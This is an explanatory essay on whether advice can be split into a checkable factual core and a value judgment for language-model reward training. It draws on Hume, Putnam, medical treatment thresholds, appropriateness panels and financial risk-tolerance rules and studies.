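# Fact and value in advice: how far a recommendation can be split for checking and reward

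## What it means to split advice into fact and judgment

Advice is a recommendation to someone who has a decision to make. It rests on facts about the world and on a view of what matters, and people often put both into one short sentence. When a financial adviser tells a client, "this investment is too risky for you," the claim depends on how often such investments lose money and on how much loss is worth bearing for a given gain. When a doctor tells a patient, "this treatment is appropriate," the claim depends on what the treatment does to people with the patient's condition and on which side effects are acceptable for which benefits. Both are mixed statements, meaning that their truth or acceptability depends both on how the world is and on what someone values.

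Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how statements of fact relate to statements of value. The question now also matters for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Companies train these models partly by scoring their answers, and many training schemes of 2025 and 2026 send the checkable parts of an answer to one assessor and the rest to another. Whether that makes sense for advice depends on whether a statement that mixes fact and value can be separated into the two.

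### The obvious split

The obvious way to divide the investment sentence is to put a figure on the risk. Suppose the adviser has in mind a fund with a one in five chance of losing a third of its value within five years. The sentence then becomes that figure plus the judgment that the risk is "too much". An analyst with the price history and a decent model of the market can dispute the figure without meeting the client. Whether the risk is too much depends on the client's savings, plans and tolerance for losses, which aren't in the price history.

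The treatment sentence can be split the same way. A drug might prevent four strokes and cause two serious bleeds for every hundred patients who take it for five years. Clinical trials estimate this effect size, the difference that a treatment makes. The word "appropriate" adds the judgment that avoiding four strokes is worth two bleeds and five years of tablets.

In each case the figure is the statement's factual core, which someone could check without taking a view on what matters. The rest is the evaluative residue. Separating them is often good practice even when no machine is involved. A patient who hears the figures of four and two can disagree with the doctor about whether the drug is worth taking without disputing what it does.

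### How a model learns from a reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a procedure gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high scorers more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had their model write eight answers to each prompt and scored each answer relative to the average of the eight. They point out that a systematic mistake in the scoring procedure becomes an incentive.

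*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes several sources for the numerical reward. People can compare answers, and a second model can learn to predict their preferences. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code. For tasks with no such test, developers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language model scores the answer on each criterion. The RLHF Book, a textbook on training from human feedback, uses human preferences for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and automatic verification for domains where a program can check correctness.

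Advice mixes fact and judgment, and so do medical answers. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the quality of a medical answer depends on factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning. This mix is the reason for using a hybrid reward, a training signal that combines checks of factual claims with a judgment of overall quality. A hybrid reward needs a checker, the program or model that marks a factual claim as supported or not, and a judge, the person or model that scores what the checker does not cover.

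Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) built such a reward at Meta, described in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. For the checker, a language model breaks the answer into single claims, a search engine fetches evidence for each, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The judge is a language model that compares the answer with one from a reference model and picks the better. The reward needed both parts. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details were scarce, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A checker would pass all of those facts. A judge would probably mark the answer down, but Chen and colleagues did not trust a judge to check facts, because a language model assessing a long answer can itself hallucinate false statements.

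Their full reward cut the rate of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points over six benchmarks, while the answers grew more detailed. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model by the same method and saw no significant gain over the untrained one. They ran only a tenth of the original training steps, so their result does not refute the method. They also found that 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained claims that were supported by evidence but irrelevant to the prompt, which bears more directly on the design.

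Other papers draw the line between fact and judgment differently. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates "subjective" dimensions such as helpfulness, which a judge scores by comparing two answers, from "objective" ones such as mathematical correctness or a word limit, which a program scores one answer at a time. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose training set includes 3,000 synthetic prompts that ask for decision support, uses programs only for what they can test exactly, such as length or required phrases. Language models assess everything about meaning, including both false risk figures and poor judgments about the client.

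Yu and colleagues decide criterion by criterion. Their checker may test a value found in the answer, such as a time or a number, but never a verdict that a model reached while reading the answer. Without that rule, a designer could make any judgment look like a fact by rephrasing it. For example, "The answer correctly states that this fund is too risky" is a judgment phrased as a true-or-false item, and a checker would return true or false for it.

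### Is and ought

The idea that facts and judgments differ in kind, and don't just need different assessors, owes much to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40, online at Standard Ebooks), Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder and find the fact that makes it vicious. He argues that the reader will find motives, passions and thoughts, but no vice until they look inward and notice a feeling of disapproval. He then remarks that writers on morals move from "is" and "is not" to "ought" without saying so. He objects that "ought" "expresses some new relation or affirmation", which the writer must give a reason for.

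The claim that the fund has a one in five chance of losing a third of its value does not by itself imply that the fund is too risky for the client. A client with money to spare and a taste for gambling can accept the first claim and reject the second without contradiction. To conclude that the fund is too risky, an adviser needs a further premise, for instance that nobody in this client's position should run more than a one in ten chance of such a loss. That premise is a judgment about what matters, which data on the fund cannot establish.

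Scholars disagree over how strong a claim Hume was making, and *Hume's Moral Philosophy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main readings. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises, a principle R. M. Hare called "Hume's Law". Other interpreters take Hume to say only that strict demonstration cannot discover virtue and vice, or that nobody could first acquire those ideas without feeling approval and disapproval. On this last reading, someone who already has the ideas can infer a moral conclusion from facts about a person's character, and Hume himself often does so.

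Advice needs only a small part of this, that the risk figure does not by itself settle the recommendation. Even someone who thinks values are a special kind of fact can accept that, since, as *Thick Ethical Concepts*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes, there could still be an important gap between the evaluative and the non-evaluative. So Hume's Law does not justify treating the judge's share as mere taste, and there may be better and worse answers to whether avoiding four strokes is worth two bleeds. The commentator Francis Snare observed that on the dominant reading Hume must simply assume that no purely factual proposition is itself evaluative, an assumption that will matter later.

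### A distinction and a dichotomy

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (2002) accepted a distinction between fact and value but rejected a dichotomy between them. He argued that an ordinary distinction has a range of application and, unsurprisingly, sometimes fails to apply. Philosophers turn it into a dichotomy when they require it to classify every judgment in every area. People are tempted to do this with Hume's gap when they infer that every meaningful statement must fall on one side of it or the other.

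His model case is the logical positivists, an early twentieth-century school that sorted all statements into truths of meaning ("all bachelors are unmarried"), claims that observation can test, and nonsense, and classed ethics as nonsense. The positivists knew that everyday sentences are often too vague to sort, so they offered the speaker a set of precise reformulations, assuming that whichever one the speaker picked would fit one of the three categories. If a sentence still could not be sorted, they concluded that the speaker was confused. Trying to classify "this treatment is appropriate" as either a claim about drugs or an opinion follows a similar procedure.

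In Putnam's deflated version of the fact/value distinction, one can tell ethical judgments from other judgments, as one can tell chemical judgments from other judgments, and doing so helps in some contexts. This implies nothing about what the remaining judgments have in common, or about whether reason applies to ethics. Putnam also noticed that writers in this tradition discussed ethics as if it were the whole of value, but advice also contains value judgments that aren't moral, such as "too risky for you". The form of a statement need not show that it is a value judgment, since "too risky" has the same grammar as "too heavy". Putnam remarks that readers recognise an "ought" by understanding what the statement means.

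Salis, in *Putnam's Alethic Pluralism and the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, doubts that the modest version is stable. If description and evaluation are as tangled as Putnam argues, then no area of discourse is purely factual, and the distinction is only a convenience. Salis raises this as an objection to Putnam's late theory of truth, which depends on a real difference between factual and non-factual areas. A convenient distinction is enough for a training scheme, which can identify the claims a checker can mark reliably without settling what facts are.

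Problems arise when designers treat whatever the checker cannot mark as a matter of judgment. In the system of Yu and colleagues, the judge must decide, among other things, whether an answer conveys the same meaning as a reference text in different words. That question is hard to automate, but it involves little value judgment. The judge gets whatever the checker cannot handle, so Putnam's warning about remainders applies: the questions left over may have nothing in common except that they fall outside the other category.

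### What a clean split requires

Some sentences split easily into fact and judgment. "This fund charges two per cent a year, and nobody should pay more than one" makes one statement of each kind. Someone with no opinion on fees can look up what the fund charges, and someone who has never heard of the fund can decide what fees are worth paying. Together, their answers give the full meaning of the original sentence and add nothing to it.

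To generalise, let S be a mixed statement, F its factual core and E its evaluative residue. The split of S into F and E is clean when three conditions hold:

- a checker can settle F without taking a view on what matters;
- a judge can settle E without knowing whether F is true;
- F and E together are equivalent to S, so that anyone who accepts both must accept S, and anyone who accepts S must accept both.

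The condition on E is harder to meet than it looks, because nobody can assess the word "appropriate" on its own. The judge needs a fuller value judgment that the doctor never stated, such as "preventing four strokes is worth causing two serious bleeds". The judge can assess that statement without knowing whether the drug has either effect.

Hume's point also doesn't establish equivalence. Adding a value premise until the recommendation follows shows only that F and E together imply S. The converse fails, because a client can agree that the fund is too risky without accepting the adviser's figure of one in five, or any figure at all. If the true chance turns out to be one in four, the checker marks the adviser's figure as wrong, even though the higher risk strengthens the case for the advice.

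Rubric designers ask for something close to the first two conditions. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric partly by its division into mutually independent units that assessors can evaluate separately, but it does not require the units to add back up to the quality of the whole answer. Weng and colleagues argue that scoring criteria one by one can miss the trade-offs between them, which are most of what "appropriate" expresses, so they add a separate score for the answer as a whole.

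Advice may not split cleanly into fact and judgment, for four reasons. First, it may rely on an unstated threshold for what counts as too much, enough or worth it, so a correct figure doesn't settle the verdict. Second, the judgment may depend on the person, so nobody can assess it without knowing that person's savings, fears and plans. Third, a single word may both describe and evaluate, as "reckless" does, and philosophers dispute whether the description and the evaluation can be separated. Fourth, the factual part may itself contain a value judgment, because accepting a claim as established means deciding how much evidence is enough, and the right amount depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

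## The threshold inside "this treatment is appropriate"

An unstated threshold is the easiest of these four obstacles to deal with, because medicine has had a formula for it since 1975. A treatment's benefits and harms are usually different kinds of thing, so comparing them requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit. Once someone states that judgment as a ratio, the threshold can be calculated.

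### The treatment threshold

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the formula for a doctor who isn't sure whether a patient has a disease, has no further test to order, and must either treat or not. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. The patient either has the disease or doesn't, and either gets the treatment or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good it is for the patient. The benefit B is the difference that treatment makes to someone who has the disease. The harm H is what treatment costs someone who doesn't have it, through side effects for instance. If the probability of disease is p, treating gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. Treatment is therefore the better choice when

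p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (B + H).

Suppose a doctor thinks missing a certain infection is nine times as bad as giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. Then H / (B + H) is 1/10, and the doctor should treat any patient whose chance of infection is above 10%. A colleague who worries more about side effects might put the ratio at three, which raises the threshold to 25%. If a patient has a 15% chance of infection, the first doctor will call antibiotics appropriate and the second won't, though they agree on the 15%.

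Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, rearrange the formula to start from the probability, p, and ask how many times worse undertreating must be than overtreating before treatment makes sense. The answer is (1 − p) / p, which is 4 at a probability of 20%. Their example is a healthy woman of 40 whose urine test happens to show bacteria. She has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so antibiotics make sense only if leaving her untreated would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They judge, without putting a number on either harm, that it wouldn't be, which matches current treatment recommendations. They think few doctors use the original formula because it requires all those numbers at the start.

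Many thresholds in medicine have no visible derivation. For patients who have had a blood clot in a vein, many guidelines classify a risk of recurrence above 30% over five years as high, and a risk of 3% or less as low. Djulbegovic and colleagues remark that it isn't clear how anyone calculated those cut-offs. A checker that confirmed a patient's risk was "high" by such a guideline would be applying somebody's view of how much risk is too much.

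### Twenty strokes and eight bleeds

Suppose, using invented figures, that a drug prevents 20 strokes and causes 8 major bleeds each year among 1,000 patients who take it. If a major bleed is w times as bad as a stroke, the 8 bleeds do as much harm as 8 × w strokes. The drug is then worth taking if 8 × w is less than 20, that is, if w is less than 2.5. Someone who thinks a bleed is half as bad as a stroke should therefore take it, while someone who thinks a bleed is three times as bad should not.

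The facts in this recommendation are the numbers 20 and 8, and the value judgment is the ratio w, which no trial of the drug can measure. The recommendation follows from multiplying 8 by w and comparing the result with 20. Advice doesn't split more cleanly than this, and all three conditions for a clean split hold as long as the doctor includes the figures in the advice. The doctor can even leave the ratio to the patient and say that the drug is worth taking if a bleed is less than 2.5 times as bad as a stroke. A language model could also learn to give advice in this conditional form.

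It matters whether the judge estimates w or only says whether it is below the limit. If the trial was wrong and the drug causes 12 bleeds, the limit on w falls from 2.5 to about 1.7. An estimate of "about 2" can still be compared with the new limit, but "yes, less than 2.5" may not show whether w is above or below it.

| How many times as bad a bleed is as a stroke (w) | Net benefit with 8 bleeds | Net benefit with 12 bleeds |
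|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 14 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 |
| 3 | −4 | −16 |

The net benefit is the number of strokes prevented per 1,000 patients a year, minus the bleeds expressed as an equivalent number of strokes. The mistake about bleeds reverses the verdict only for people whose ratio lies between about 1.7 and 2.5. For everyone else the advice is as good or as bad as it would be without the mistake. How much a factual error matters therefore depends on the value judgment, and a checker that only counts errors doesn't account for this.

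The 20 strokes prevented per 1,000 patients is also an average. Suppose 30 in 1,000 of these patients would have a stroke without the drug, and it prevents two thirds of those strokes. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a second threshold for preventive treatments. Treatment is worthwhile only if the patient's untreated risk exceeds the rate of treatment harm, multiplied by the harm's relative value and divided by the share of events prevented. If bleeds and strokes are equally bad, the threshold is 8 divided by two thirds, or 12 in 1,000. A patient with a risk of 10 in 1,000 should decline a drug that suits the average patient, even if both consider bleeds and strokes equally bad. A doctor who says "appropriate for you" needs to know the patient's own risk as well as the ratio.

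*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to find the ratio, including the standard gamble. A person chooses between living some years in poorer health for certain and a gamble that gives either the same number of years in normal health or death. The interviewer changes the odds until the person has no preference. If someone would accept up to a 30% risk of death to escape the effects of a stroke, but only up to 10% to escape those of a major bleed, w is one third. The answers shift with the wording of the question, and the interviews take time, so researchers often use averages from population surveys, which may not match an individual patient's preferences.

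### A "sufficiently wide margin"

Panels that decide which operations are appropriate don't usually work with an explicit ratio. In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a method to measure how often patients received procedures they didn't need or missed ones they did. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) defines a procedure as appropriate if its expected health benefit exceeds its expected harm by a "sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing", without considering cost.

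The researchers first review the evidence and list about 200 to over 3,000 clinical scenarios. One describes a patient who has severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, disease in two coronary arteries, a weakened heart, and low to moderate surgical risk. A panel of experts, traditionally nine, then rates the procedure for each scenario from 1, where the harms greatly outweigh the benefits, to 9, where the benefits greatly outweigh the harms. Panellists do this alone at home, then meet for a day or two to see how the others voted, discuss the differences and rate everything again, with no pressure to agree. The procedure counts as appropriate for a scenario if the median rating is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panel is badly divided, the procedure counts as uncertain whatever the median.

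This definition requires two value judgments where the drug example required one. The panellist needs a rate of exchange to work out how far benefit exceeds harm, and then has to decide how large a margin is enough. If bleeds and strokes are equally bad, the drug in the example has a net benefit of 12 strokes per 1,000 patients. A panellist who thinks any net benefit is enough should call the drug appropriate, and one who wants at least 15 should not, even if they agree about the drug's effects and about how bad bleeds and strokes are.

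The method's list of harms already includes anxiety, pain and time lost from work, so the margin is hard to defend as an allowance for uncounted burdens. It reflects a preference for leaving people alone unless treatment clearly helps them. That preference may well be sensible, but no evidence about the procedure establishes it. RAND describes the method as a way of agreeing "how science should be interpreted in the real world", which covers only part of the panel's job. The method also has a stricter category, "necessary", for procedures that a doctor must offer. These need a "reasonable chance" of helping and a benefit that is "not small", which adds two more thresholds without figures.

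Fitch and colleagues say that panellists must ignore cost and must picture an average patient, with an average doctor in an average hospital, although cost and the particular patient, doctor and hospital bear on most real decisions. Including cost requires another exchange rate, between money and health. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, published in October 2025, uses the same threshold as Pauker and Kassirer, but defines the benefit as the healthy years gained, multiplied by what a decision maker would pay for one, minus the price of the treatment. The threshold therefore depends on the price and on the value of a healthy year.

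Patients' preferences are harder to put back into the rating. Herman, Whitley and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness*, reconvened two panels that had rated spinal manipulation and mobilisation, hands-on treatments for back and neck pain. They asked the panels to rate the treatments again after seeing evidence on what patients wanted and what the treatments cost. The evidence on preferences changed 8 of several thousand ratings for back pain and 162 of 8,184 for neck pain, and the evidence on costs changed 3 in total. Yet most panellists said that preferences could change their ratings. Some explained that the individual patient's preferences are what count, and the researchers had given them averages.

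Different panels also reach different verdicts. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran three separate nine-member panels for each of two procedures, hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. The panels agreed on whether revascularisation was inappropriate in 94 to 96% of scenarios, and on whether hysterectomy was inappropriate in 88, 70 and 74%. These percentages overstate the method's reliability, because panels that seldom call anything inappropriate will mostly agree by chance. Two panels that each rejected a random 5% of scenarios would agree on about 90% of them.

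The kappa statistic adjusts agreement for chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.52 for inappropriate revascularisation, 0.51 for inappropriate hysterectomy and 0.83 for necessary revascularisation. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of operations judged inappropriate varied by 100%. They concluded that the criteria may help compare populations but should not by themselves direct an individual's care.

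Some of this disagreement is probably about facts. Fitch and colleagues suspect that the method is most reliable where the evidence is strong, and the evidence was much stronger for revascularisation than for hysterectomy. The panels' factual judgment has also held up in one test. In 1984 a panel rated surgery to clear the neck arteries when only one randomised trial existed. Six more trials over 14 years confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. But some of the disagreement looks like a difference in what panellists count as worth doing. On mixed panels, doctors who perform the procedure give it the highest average ratings, followed by specialists in related fields and then primary care doctors, though all of them receive the same review of the evidence. Surgeons may know things about their operations that the review leaves out, and a rating of 8 or 4 doesn't record which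 explanation is right.

### Futile for whom?

A doctor can also call a treatment "inappropriate" when nobody disputes what it does. *Futile Care* (Veatch and Spicer, Health Progress, 1993) discusses Helga Wanglie, who broke her hip at 86 and, after a series of complications, was permanently unconscious on a ventilator. Her doctors unanimously called further treatment "medically inappropriate". Her husband wanted it to continue because he held that human life is sacred, and he said that she had thought so too. Both sides agreed that she would stay unconscious and that the ventilator would keep her alive.

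Veatch and Spicer separate two meanings of "futile". A physiologically futile treatment will not produce the effect that the patient or family wants. A normatively futile treatment will produce it, but someone judges that the effect is of no benefit. The difference is whether people disagree about what will happen or about what it is worth. Veatch and Spicer presume that doctors are right about the first question but give them no special authority on the second. They admit that the first is only "more or less" a matter of science, since scientific findings involve some value judgments, but they think this rarely decides a case.

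Their comparison with Karen Ann Quinlan supports the distinction. In 1975 Quinlan was also permanently unconscious, but her doctor thought the ventilator medically appropriate and her father wanted it stopped. So doctors had called the same kind of treatment, with the same effect, both appropriate and inappropriate because they viewed unconscious life differently.

The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a different view in its ethics opinion on such requests. It agrees that "futile" has no single definition, because the meaning depends on a particular patient's values and goals. But it allows doctors to judge whether a treatment is appropriate, not just predict its effects, provided that they weigh its risks and likely benefits "in light of the patient's goals for care". Doctors need not provide treatment that cannot reasonably be expected to achieve the agreed goals.

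Agreeing on a goal turns many value questions into factual ones. Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, imagines a man with a gangrenous toe who refuses an amputation. If he refuses because he thinks the operation won't save his life, he and his doctor share a goal, and medical evidence can show who is right. If he would rather die with ten toes than live with nine, no study could settle their disagreement. Groll warns that people can use the same word for their goal and still disagree in this second way. A patient who wants a surgeon to remove a healthy leg, and a surgeon who refuses, may both say they are aiming at the patient's health.

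Groll also argues against Veatch that doctors often do know what is best for a patient. They have no special expertise about whether keeping a toe is worth dying for, but that doesn't mean they can't recognise a bad choice.

Judging a treatment by the patient's goals doesn't remove the threshold, because someone still has to decide what chance of success lets the patient "reasonably" expect it to work. By the arithmetic of Nixon and colleagues, a treatment with a 1% chance of achieving what the patient wants is worth trying if missing a success would be more than 99 times as bad as a pointless attempt. A patient with one overriding wish might well say that it would be. If talking fails and no other doctor will take the patient, the AMA puts the physician under no ethical obligation to offer the treatment. Veatch and Spicer think the physician must still provide it, as long as it will predictably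 prolong life, the funding is fair, and the physician is competent to give it and already has a relationship with the patient.

### One boy, several recommendations

In 2024 Yu, Healey and colleagues showed how easily the value judgment in a language model's medical advice can change. Their case was a 14-year-old boy who had always been shorter than about 90% of boys his age, with no known cause. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a test. Normal is above 10 in the United States and above 7 in many other countries, so even the diagnosis depends on which threshold is used. Two years of daily injections might add a couple of centimetres or nothing, with a small risk of side effects. The researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to respond to the case as the boy's doctor, as his insurance company, or as his parents.

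Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports GPT-4's answers in two of these roles. As an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones, it recommended treatment. As an insurer's representative, it gave a scientifically grounded case for refusing to pay for the same boy's treatment. This is one case with an old model, and a model playing an insurer may choose different facts to mention as well as weigh the same facts differently. But it shows that a recommendation can reverse without the model receiving new medical information.

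A model also has a default recommendation when nobody assigns it a role. Yu, Healey and colleagues trace this default partly to the people who rate a model's answers during training. About 40 contractors rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. They had no particular patient's trade-offs to apply. How a model responds when patients state their own values is a separate question.

Isaac Kohane, a co-author of that article, later tested models against his own judgment. According to Harvard Magazine, he decided which patient should have priority in each of 200 simulated pairs, then gave the same choices to GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The models mostly agreed with him on straightforward pairs but much less on ambiguous ones, especially when both patients had urgent needs. When he showed them sample decisions, GPT-4 moved closer to his choices and Claude moved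 further away. One doctor's choices are a weak standard for priorities, since other doctors might rank the patients differently. Kohane's Human Values Project aims to compare models with clinicians' decisions in places including rural India and cities in China and the United States.

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, wrote 60 short medical dilemmas, each ending in a yes-or-no question about a proposed action, and put each one three times to five models, the newest from 2025. Four of the models answered yes to between 39 and 44% of the questions. The fifth and smallest, Meta's Llama-3-8B, answered yes to 17%. Pairs of models gave the same majority answer 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. These figures are close to those for inappropriate surgery in the panels of Shekelle and colleagues, but the tasks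 are too different for the similarity to mean much.

The models split on 27 of the 59 dilemmas that all five answered. Llama was the only dissenter in 13 of those, so the other four disagreed among themselves on 14, about a quarter of the 59. The audit has no reference answers, and Mitsuyama and colleagues don't say which model was right. They also compared the models' reasons in seven dilemmas where every answer was no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially. A judge who scores only the verdict would treat those answers as equivalent. The dilemmas had a median length of 18 words, which leaves little room for a patient's goals, so the models had to do much of the weighing themselves.

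## The person inside "too risky for you"

A longer question can include the person's own goals, and advice can then refer to them. "This investment is too risky for you" is about what one client can afford to lose and is prepared to lose. That looks like a fact about the client, like their age or an allergy to penicillin. If it is, there may be nothing left for a judge to decide. An analyst can work out how risky the investment is, someone with the client's file can find out how much risk the client tolerates, and the sentence is true if the risk exceeds that tolerance. A gambler and a nervous saver could agree that the investment is too risky for a particular retired teacher, whatever they would do with their own money.

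"For you" can mean "by your own standards", as when a waiter warns a customer who hates chillies that a dish is too hot. It can also mean "for someone in your position", judged by the speaker's standards. A mother who tells her adult son that a motorbike is too risky for him, knowing that he badly wants one, is combining facts about him, such as his poor eyesight, with her own view of how much danger is acceptable, not his.

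Only the first reading turns the value into a fact about the person, and even then the recommendation needs the further premise that the client's own attitude should decide. Most people would probably accept that premise for an adult's savings, but a client might reject it and say, "I know I'm too timid, so tell me what a sensible person would do." The harder question in practice is whether the client has a definite attitude that an adviser can discover.

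### Able to lose, willing to lose

Regulators in the United States and Europe expect advisers to ask about a client's capacity for loss and willingness to take risk. Capacity is how much the client could lose and still pay the bills and meet important commitments. Willingness is how much the client is prepared to lose for the chance of a higher return. A rich client may have plenty of capacity but little willingness, and an indebted client who enjoys speculating may have the opposite.

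The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, defines risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for greater potential returns. FINRA recognises in its guidance that a customer can have one without the other. Customers who won't need their money for decades can generally wait out a bad market, but some don't want to, and others can't because of something else in their lives. Under FINRA's rule, *2111. Suitability*, brokers may not recommend an investment unless they reasonably believe that the customer has the financial ability to meet the commitment.

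That rule does not apply to recommendations under Regulation Best Interest, the standard for brokers who advise ordinary savers. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Bulletin* lists financial situation and risk tolerance as separate parts of an investor's profile. It treats compliance as an "objective evaluation" that depends on the particular investor, so a broker can't defend a recommendation just by saying they believed in it.

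The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) separates the two more sharply. Its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), which interpret the European Union's main law on investment services, treat the ability to bear losses as part of the client's financial situation and risk tolerance as part of the client's objectives. A reform directive that negotiators agreed on in December 2025 also listed them as separate factors, according to the European Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*. But Mulder (2026) reported in *EU Friday* that Parliament voted down the directive in November 2026, so the existing guidelines still apply.

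Capacity is mostly a matter of fact. Suppose a client has $40,000 and needs $35,000 of it next spring for a deposit on a house. If the fund falls by a third, the client will have about $27,000 and won't be able to buy. An adviser can establish all of this from a bank statement and a contract. But the client has to judge whether waiting another year for the house would be a disaster or a nuisance, so even capacity involves a threshold, like the one for treating a patient.

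### A formula for the right share of stocks

In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out how much of their wealth an investor should hold in stocks if the rest earns a safe rate of interest. In the simplest version of his model, the investor has no other income, stocks have a constant average return and volatility, and the investor keeps readjusting the mix. Each extra bit of stock adds expected return in proportion to the amount held, but the cost of the risk grows with the square of that amount. If w is the share of wealth in stocks, the yearly gain over holding no stocks is

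w × (expected excess return) − ½ × (risk aversion) × w² × (variance).

The excess return is what stocks earn above the safe rate, and the variance is the volatility squared. The gain is largest when

w = (expected excess return) / (risk aversion × variance).

This is the Merton share. Risk aversion is the only number in it that describes the client. One way to picture risk aversion is to ask how large a possible gain someone would need to accept an even chance of losing 10% of their wealth. A person with a risk aversion of 2 needs a gain of 12.5%, and a person with a risk aversion of 5 needs about 20%.

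With an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, the variance is 0.0324. The best share to hold in stocks is then 0.05 / (2 × 0.0324), or 77%, at a risk aversion of 2, and 31% at a risk aversion of 5. It is 60% when risk aversion is about 2.6. If "too risky" means "more than the best share", then "60% in stocks is too risky for you" is true only for people whose risk aversion is above about 2.6. Someone who knew the excess return, the volatility and the person's risk aversion could check the sentence without having any opinion about risk.

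| Risk aversion | Gain needed to accept an even chance of losing 10% | Best share in stocks | Yearly gain at the best share | Yearly gain at 60% in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 77% | 1.93% | 1.83% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 51% | 1.29% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 20.4% | 31% | 0.77% | 0.08% |
| 6 | 26.7% | 26% | 0.64% | −0.50% |

The gains in the last two columns, which are percentages of wealth after subtracting the cost of risk, show that the definition of "too risky" matters. For a client with a risk aversion of 3, a 60% stock share is higher than the best share, but the mistake costs the equivalent of 0.04% of wealth a year, which hardly anyone would notice. A 60% share is worse than holding no stocks only when risk aversion is above about 5.1. An adviser could reasonably start calling 60% "too risky" at 2.7, at 5.2, or somewhere between. The judgment therefore needs a margin, as the appropriateness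 ratings of medical panels do, and the client's risk aversion doesn't determine that margin.

The market figures aren't easy to check either. Ross and Lo (2026) point out in *One Size Fits None* that the best portfolio depends on contested assumptions about returns and risk aversion. With a volatility of 18%, even a hundred years of data would leave a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points on the average return. If the true excess return is 3.2%, a 60% share is too high for anyone with a risk aversion over about 1.6. If it is 6.8%, the cut-off is 3.5.

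The formula also leaves out most of what regulators mean by capacity. If two clients are equally risk-averse, it gives the same percentage to one who needs the money for a house next spring and one who won't touch it for thirty years. More elaborate versions include wages, future spending and the time left to invest, but they need more assumptions.

### The same person, asked twice

Advisers ask a question about risk and the client ticks a box; they don't observe a number like 2.6. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the same people answer that question again. Its main data come from the Survey of Consumer Finances, an American survey of household wealth, which asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. The four possible answers ranged from substantial risk to none. Among 3,712 households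 in which the same person replied both times, 41% gave a different answer the second time.

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people probably did change their minds. But the average answer barely changed, and a smaller European study with no crisis between interviews found something similar. After six months, about a third of its participants had changed their answers by two or more points on a 0-to-10 scale.

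Bakshi and colleagues then gave the profiles of 800 households to seven language models from five companies, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each profile listed age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and the answer to the risk question. The models recommended what percentage of its financial assets each household should hold in stocks. Each household appeared once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, and nothing else in the profile changed.

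When the answer differed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models can't explain the difference. In Merton's formula, risk aversion has to double for the share in stocks to fall from 60% to 30%, which is a large change for a client whose age, income and wealth are the same.

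Advice should respond to the client's answer to some extent. Bakshi and colleagues used classical test theory, a standard way of handling unreliable measurements, to estimate how much. They assume that an answer is the client's true attitude plus random error. The two answers correlate at 0.47, and the other facts in the profile predict 21% of the variation between people. The best estimate of a client's attitude then starts from what those facts predict and moves towards the stated answer by

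(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

of the distance. If people with similar age, income and wealth usually choose level 2 on the four-level scale and this client chooses level 3, the estimate is 2.33.

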